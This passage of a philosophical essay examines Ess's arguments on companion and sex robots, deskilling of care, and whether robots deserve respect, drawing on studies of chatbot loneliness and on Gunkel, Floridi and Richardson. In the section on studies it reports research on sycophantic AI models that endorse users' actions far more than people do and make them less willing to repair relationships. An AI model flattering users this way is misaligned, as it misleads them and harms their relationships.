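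People might also learn from robots themselves. In *Designing Virtuous Sex Robots* (2019), Peeters and Haselager use virtue ethics, as Ess does, but ask how a robot could help people cultivate virtues. They suggest that a sex robot designed to teach its user about consent might train compassion in supervised therapy. The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson, who directed the Campaign Against Sex Robots, took the opposite view in a 2016 talk in Toronto that Motherboard reported. She described empathy as responding to what another person thinks and feels, and a robot has no thoughts or feelings to respond to.

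Sparrow (2020) adds to this doubt in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*. He thinks cruelty to a robot can reveal a real vice, but he sees no reason to praise someone for being kind to one. His view concerns what kindness to a robot shows about a person, so it leaves open whether practising on robots makes people kinder. A medical student who is gentle with a dummy deserves no special credit, but may still be gentler with patients later.

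### What the studies have found

A direct test of deskilling would measure how well people care for others, give some of them a robot or chatbot for a year or more, and then measure again. The main studies of AI companionship measure other things, usually loneliness, and most involve chatbots rather than robots.

Chatbots can make people feel less lonely for a while. In experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025), talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, the benefit recurred over a week. Much of it seemed to come from feeling heard. This supports Levy's prediction that machines can comfort people, but a week-long study is too short to show whether people lose an ability that takes years to build.

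A longer experiment by Fang and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had more mixed results. It followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning them to a text chatbot or one of two voice versions, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more and to socialise less with other people. This seems to fit Ess's prediction, but participants largely decided for themselves how long to talk, so the study doesn't show whether heavy use made people withdraw or withdrawn people used the chatbot more. It also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

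Surveys have the same problem. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and analysed more than 4,000 chat sessions donated by 244 of them. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship. People who used them this way reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively and had little support from other people. But the same pattern would be expected if unhappy people turned to chatbots for company, even if the chatbots did them no harm.

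The largest of these surveys is a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which 404 Media reported in November 2026 in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though this is again only a correlation. About 93 per cent of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had used an AI companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have had a strong friendship in person. So most companion users had not replaced people altogether, as Ess's 2016 warning supposed. His 2025 version, in which partial use also does harm, applies to many more of them.

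Research on flattery offers better evidence about social abilities. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, talking to a flattering model made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

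Because the researchers randomly assigned people to the models, the difference is an effect of the models and not just a correlation. The effect was on people's willingness to make up after a quarrel, which is close to what Ess means by an art of being human. But the study found a change in intentions after a brief exchange, not a lasting loss of ability. It also compared more flattering AI with less flattering AI, so the problem is a design that companies could change. They seem unlikely to, since users prefer the flattery.

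The best-known recent evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four centres in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes over the same months may have contributed to the fall. Spotting growths is also a narrower skill than caring for a parent. But the study measured how well people performed without the machine after they had begun using it, which is the kind of evidence needed to test Vallor's argument.

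There is less research on physical robots, and much of it concerns older people. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, reviewed nine studies and found that six reported a significant fall in loneliness, particularly those using social robots. These results matter to the people receiving care, but they don't address Vallor's question. In the example above, such a study would record that Ruth's father felt less lonely in the evenings but would not test Ruth.

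Together, the studies give Ess reason to worry about heavy use and designs that flatter users. They don't show that companion robots make people less able to love or care, and they don't support his claim that this loss is already under way.

### Does it matter that the robot doesn't care?

Even if nobody's abilities declined, something might still be wrong with a bond in which only one side feels anything. Two other contributors to the 2023 book take up this question, each making her own argument rather than simply answering Ess.

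Eva Weber-Guskar considers Replika, a chatbot that people use as a friend or partner. She agrees that a relationship with it can't be comparable to one between people, but she denies that the lack of mutuality alone rules out every emotional relationship with such a system. Many people are attached to someone who doesn't return the feeling, such as a dead parent or a favourite author, and others don't usually think this is wrong. On this view, a relationship with Replika is wrong only if there is another problem, such as the user being deceived or neglecting other people. Ess could agree with most of this, since he also allows that social robots can be used well without providing a full human relationship.

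Imke von Maur is stricter, and argues in *Social Robotics and the Good Life* against using care robots to reduce loneliness. She thinks real care involves both looking after someone and having that person matter to you, so a robot that brings a resident tea and asks how they slept still isn't caring for them. A defender of such robots could reply that a lonely resident may prefer a robot's company to being alone. Von Maur answers that people who get involved with robots risk "giving up expectations of real care and true relationships".

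Weber-Guskar's argument is strongest for someone who chose the chatbot, knows what it is and has other people to turn to. Von Maur's applies most clearly to someone with little choice, such as a care home resident whose family has stopped visiting. The resident's loneliness score might improve after the robot arrives, and the family might take that as a reason to stay away.

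## Do people owe robots respect?

Ess's view of love raises a problem about slavery. If people owe respect only to autonomous beings, and robots have no autonomy, an owner may use a robot purely as a means, like a slave. In his 2023 chapter, "Virtues, Robots, and Good Lives: Who Cares?", Ess admitted that Ruddick's account of sex offers "minimal, if any grounds" for objecting to this.

The robot wouldn't mind, but Ess worried about what such a relationship would do to the owner and to other people. He links men's mastery of women to their mastery of nature, and finds both in Descartes, who separated pure mind from mere matter and hoped people would become masters of the natural world. Manufacturers mostly give sex robots the bodies of young women. If people acquire virtues by practice, they presumably acquire vices the same way, and a man who regularly gives orders to such a machine may start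 to expect obedience from women.

### Ess's answer

Ess outlined his answer in an online keynote for the University of Tübingen on 13 May 2021 and set it out fully in the chapter. He starts from what he calls "default goodness", the assumption that everything that exists has some value in itself. His main source is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes everything that exists as an information object. In *Information Ethics*, Floridi (2008) proposed treating each thing as worthy of moral respect by default, "until 'proven guilty'". This value is minimal, and other considerations can easily override it. But it doesn't depend on autonomy or feeling, so a robot has it just by existing.

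Default goodness doesn't specify how people should act, so Ess turned to the ethics of care. Its early authors wrote about care between people. Berenice Fisher and Joan Tronto broadened the idea to cover everything people do to "maintain, continue, and repair" their world, including their bodies and their environment. María Puig de la Bellacasa then developed a "more than human" ethics of care that includes technologies and the rest of nature. She stressed that care requires action as well as good intentions. Christina Mörtberg, of Linnaeus University in Sweden, drew on both approaches in a lecture about "repairment" after the pandemic on 16 April 2021, four weeks before Ess's keynote. Ess credits her with much of this part of his view.

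If people deserved respect only because they exist, they would have no stronger claim to it than robots, so Ess keeps autonomy as the basis of human equality and rights. He means relational autonomy, the feminist view that people become self-governing through their relationships. A child learns to think for herself partly because adults teach her to argue and then listen to her. Ess also gives the example of *allemannsretten*, the Scandinavian right to walk and camp on other people's land, which gives everyone more freedom but obliges them to look after the land. He draws on the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who argues that autonomy in modern law includes the right to disobey the authorities and contest their accusations in court. Ess thinks that discarding autonomy as a male fiction, as some postmodern critics wanted, would also discard the best argument for women's equality.

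Antigone, Ess's model of disobedience, is also a model of care in the chapter. Her example may help his argument more than he points out. The brother she buries is dead and can't govern his own life or thank her, yet few readers think she owes his body nothing. A critic could answer that she is honouring the person he was, and that a robot was never a person.

The main change since 2016 is that Ess now thinks robots merit minimal respect and care whether or not they ever come close to autonomy. He still thinks complete sex with them is impossible.

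Ess also thinks the new kind of respect is enough to make sex with a robot good sex in Ruddick's sense. But the robot can't respect its owner, and the owner respects it as something that exists, not as someone who could refuse him, so Ess has shown at most that sex with a robot need not be contemptuous.

### Relations instead of properties

David Gunkel, of Northern Illinois University, and Mark Coeckelbergh, of the University of Vienna, think the usual way of deciding who deserves respect is mistaken. Both gave plenary lectures at the 2016 Robophilosophy conference, and neither mentions Ess in his abstract on Aarhus University's website. Coeckelbergh asked whether it is wrong to kick a robot. He proposed that philosophers sometimes postpone judgment and first look at how people live and work with these machines, because classifying a being too early can rule out relationships that might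 have been valuable.

Gunkel's fullest argument is in his own chapter, which directly follows Ess's in the 2023 book. Philosophers usually pick a property such as consciousness, check whether a being has it, and grant or deny moral status accordingly. Gunkel thinks this goes wrong in three places:

- **Choosing the property.** In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has a dozen slave girls put to death, and nobody calls it murder because only male heads of household count. Later philosophers replaced that criterion with reason, and others replaced reason with the capacity to suffer.
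- **Defining it.** The philosopher Daniel Dennett concluded that nobody can build a computer that feels pain, because nobody has settled what pain is.
- **Detecting it.** Whatever a robot does, a sceptic can put it down to clever programming.

Gunkel therefore argues that people first respond to another being as someone who matters or something that doesn't, and only afterwards find the properties that justify their response. He cites experiments in which people treated computers socially and sympathized with robots that others were abusing. He also points out that not every culture divides persons from things as Western philosophy does. In Plains Cree, for example, a toy can be inanimate until a child plays with it.

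The difficulty of detecting whether robots feel anything is a problem for Ess too, since he is confident that they don't. But the experiments show only how people respond to robots, not how they should. Ess draws the same distinction in the same book, when critics say that people don't make decisions as virtue ethics recommends. He replies that the fact that most societies have practised slavery doesn't justify it.

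A purely relational view also has trouble explaining why someone nobody cares about has value. Floridi asked another critic whether he would have no value if nobody valued him. Under default goodness he would still have value, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Gunkel could reply that meeting another being obliges people to respond, even if they ignore the obligation. He would then need to explain why meeting a robot creates that obligation but coming across a parked car doesn't.

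Ess treats Gunkel and Coeckelbergh as allies. He thanks both for their conversations and says that their relational ethics attributes default goodness to everything. Gunkel's chapter doesn't support that reading. Gunkel rejects theories that base moral status on intrinsic value, because they still let what a thing is determine how people should treat it. He does cite Ess on a different subject, using Ess's "ethical pluralism", the idea that cultures can share a norm and interpret it differently, to defend relational ethics against the charge that it permits anything. He doesn't discuss Ess's views on care or sex robots.

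Johanna Seibt, who helped to found the Robophilosophy conferences, argues that when people treat robots socially, they can be perceiving social capacities that the robots really have, even though these aren't human ones. She calls this "sociomorphing". A delivery robot that waits for someone to pass in a corridor, for example, is coordinating with that person, regardless of what, if anything, is going on inside it. Many researchers instead attribute people's social treatment of robots to anthropomorphism, the habit of projecting human traits onto other things.

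If Seibt is right, someone who steps aside and nods to the robot isn't necessarily under an illusion. That weakens the assumption that all social feeling towards robots depends on deception. But it doesn't show that people owe the robot respect. Waiting for people isn't enough to earn respect, since lift doors do that too.

### Does a robot deserve more than a toaster?

Default goodness applies to a toaster as much as to a robot, because both exist. Philip Brey (2008) raised a similar difficulty in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, objecting that on Floridi's theory a human being is as valuable as a vat of toxic waste. Floridi replied that this confuses having some value with having equal value, just as all physical things take up space but aren't all the same size. In environmental ethics, every form of life has value, but a cull is still sometimes necessary.

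This reply works for people, who on Ess's view have autonomy as well as default goodness, but not for the robot, which, like the toaster, has only default goodness.

Some critics doubt even the minimum. Himma's *There's something about Mary* concludes that Floridi's arguments fail to establish it and that ordinary intuition counts against it. Floridi puts the burden of proof on the doubters. He points out that people once refused to value slaves, women and foreigners, and that nobody now thinks they were entitled to do so until proved wrong. But slaves could suffer and protest, and their owners had to ignore plenty of evidence. A toaster provides no such evidence, and neither does a robot that has learned to say "please stop", if Ess is right about its inner life.

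Care distinguishes the two a little better, because Puig de la Bellacasa ties its obligations to particular relationships. A man who has lived with a robot for ten years might owe it repairs, or at least proper disposal when it breaks for good. But he might feel the same about an old car, so this doesn't show what is special about a social robot.

In *Sympathy for Dolores*, Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) argue from virtue ethics, as Ess does, and add a theory of social recognition. A social robot responds to its user in ways that resemble one person recognising another, so the user treats it with the same habits he uses with people. Someone who enjoys making a robot beg is therefore practising cruelty, unlike someone who throws a toaster across the kitchen in a fit of temper. They conclude that robots deserve moral consideration, but not rights or a status above that of a tool.

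They also argue that owners can't solve the problem by training themselves to feel nothing. Manufacturers design these robots to prompt sympathy, and someone who keeps suppressing it is hardly becoming more virtuous. This seems right, and it weakens Ess's suggestion that buyers are safe because they know the affection is fake. An owner might need to remember that the robot feels nothing and still avoid treating it too coldly.

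On this account, a robot deserves better treatment than a toaster, but mainly for the sake of its owner and the people around him. If the robot cannot be wronged, he does not wrong it by mistreating it. The argument also depends on habits carrying over from robots to people, and Cappuccio and colleagues acknowledged that there were no systematic long-term studies of how people interact with robots. If such studies found no carry-over, their case would be much weaker. Ess could still appeal to default goodness, but it protects robots and toasters equally.

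Ess also leaves unclear what his minimal respect forbids. He describes it as an attitude or "posture", and doesn't say whether an owner may wipe the robot's memory, lend it to a friend or sell it for parts. He allows exceptions for some kinds of therapy. He refers readers to other philosophers on the hardest case, whether anyone may simulate rape with a robot, and doesn't take a side, even though a ban on treating robots as slaves would matter most there.

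### Richardson's objection to the product

Kathleen Richardson, who founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015, objects to sex robots themselves, not just to how their owners behave. In her 2016 plenary lecture, she asked whether sex robots are as bad as killer robots. An Oxford academic had written that he signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons but would not sign one against sex robots. In her abstract for Aarhus University, Richardson suggested the difference might have something to do with who works in the field. Men dominate robotics and are also the main buyers of women's and children's bodies. She doesn't mention Ess there, though he cites her in 2023.

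Ess claims that his ethics of care would meet "some of the important critiques" of sex robots, including Richardson's point about the objectification of women and children. But his answer is about how owners treat their robots, so it doesn't address Richardson's complaint about what companies make and sell. Suppose a man buys a sex robot that looks like a twelve-year-old girl, keeps it clean, speaks to it kindly and never hurts it. He has the caring attitude Ess recommends, but a company has still made a child's body into something to buy for sex, and his tenderness may make the purchase more disturbing.

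Ess could give a better answer using his own ideas. He criticises the industry for catering to patriarchal tastes with robots that look like very young or Asian women. And if care includes everything people do to repair their world, it applies to engineers and lawmakers as well as owners. Caring about women and children might then mean never building such robots. Ess doesn't draw this conclusion, but if he did, he would largely agree with Richardson about many of the products on sale, though he could still defend a therapeutic robot with a different design.

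Richardson raises another objection, this one against relational ethics. She asks what robotics researchers think a relationship is if a machine can count as a partner in one. They may come to see it as one party making use of another, and then apply that idea to people. Gunkel accuses her of dogmatically insisting that humans are special. He adds, borrowing from the theologian Anne Foerst, that people in practice grant personhood to very few others, and may care more about their own sick dog than about earthquake victims in China. That may be accurate, but it describes the indifference that worries Richardson and gives no reason to accept it. Ess's position is stronger here because he reserves equality for autonomous persons, so a robot never gains an equal claim, however attached someone becomes to it.

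### Does valuing everything weaken human responsibility?

Ess knew of this objection long before he wrote about default goodness. In 2008 he edited a journal issue on Floridi's work in which the philosopher Rafael Capurro attacked the idea that everything has intrinsic value. By 2023 Ess was summarising Capurro's argument as a warning that this idea would undermine the value and responsibility of human beings as moral agents.

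That is stronger than what Capurro wrote. Capurro (2008), in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, argued mainly that things such as diamonds have value only because people value them, while people have a dignity beyond any price because they do the valuing. He also saw no point in artificial moral agents when the world already had six billion human ones, and he thought that holding a program morally accountable would dilute the idea of morality. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller more clearly feared that designers would escape responsibility, according to Ess's introduction to the issue, *Luciano Floridi's philosophy of information and information ethics*.

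The worry about responsibility mostly does not apply to Ess's view, because something can deserve respect without being answerable for what it does. A newborn deserves a great deal of respect but is responsible for nothing. Ess gives robots a little respect and no responsibility. If a care robot drops a patient, its default goodness does not excuse the company that built it. Ess himself answers the worry with relational autonomy, which he adopted partly to preserve the role of humans as responsible agents. Even Floridi, who thinks some artificial agents could be morally accountable, holds engineers responsible for what they design.

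Capurro's point about value is harder for Ess to answer. If things have value only because people value them, a robot has no default goodness. Floridi replied that people may be recognising value rather than creating it. Capurro answered that value makes no sense without someone to value things. In 2008 Ess thought it unclear whether anyone could reconcile the two views, and he doesn't try to in his 2023 chapter. There he lists traditions that affirm the goodness of all things, among them Buddhism, Scandinavian theologies of creation and the Reform Jewish idea of *tikkun olam*, or repairing the world. These traditions may persuade people who already belong to them, and they show that the idea isn't eccentric, but Ess offers little argument for it to people who share none of them.

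A more practical version of the worry does apply to Ess. He insists that care is work, and people have limited time for it. Someone expected to care for her father, his robot, her neighbours and the local river needs to know which comes first. Ess's commitment to human equality implies that her father comes before the robot, and few people would disagree. But the obvious reason for this ranking is that her father can be lonely or in pain and the robot can't, and default goodness was supposed to avoid relying on inner properties of this kind.
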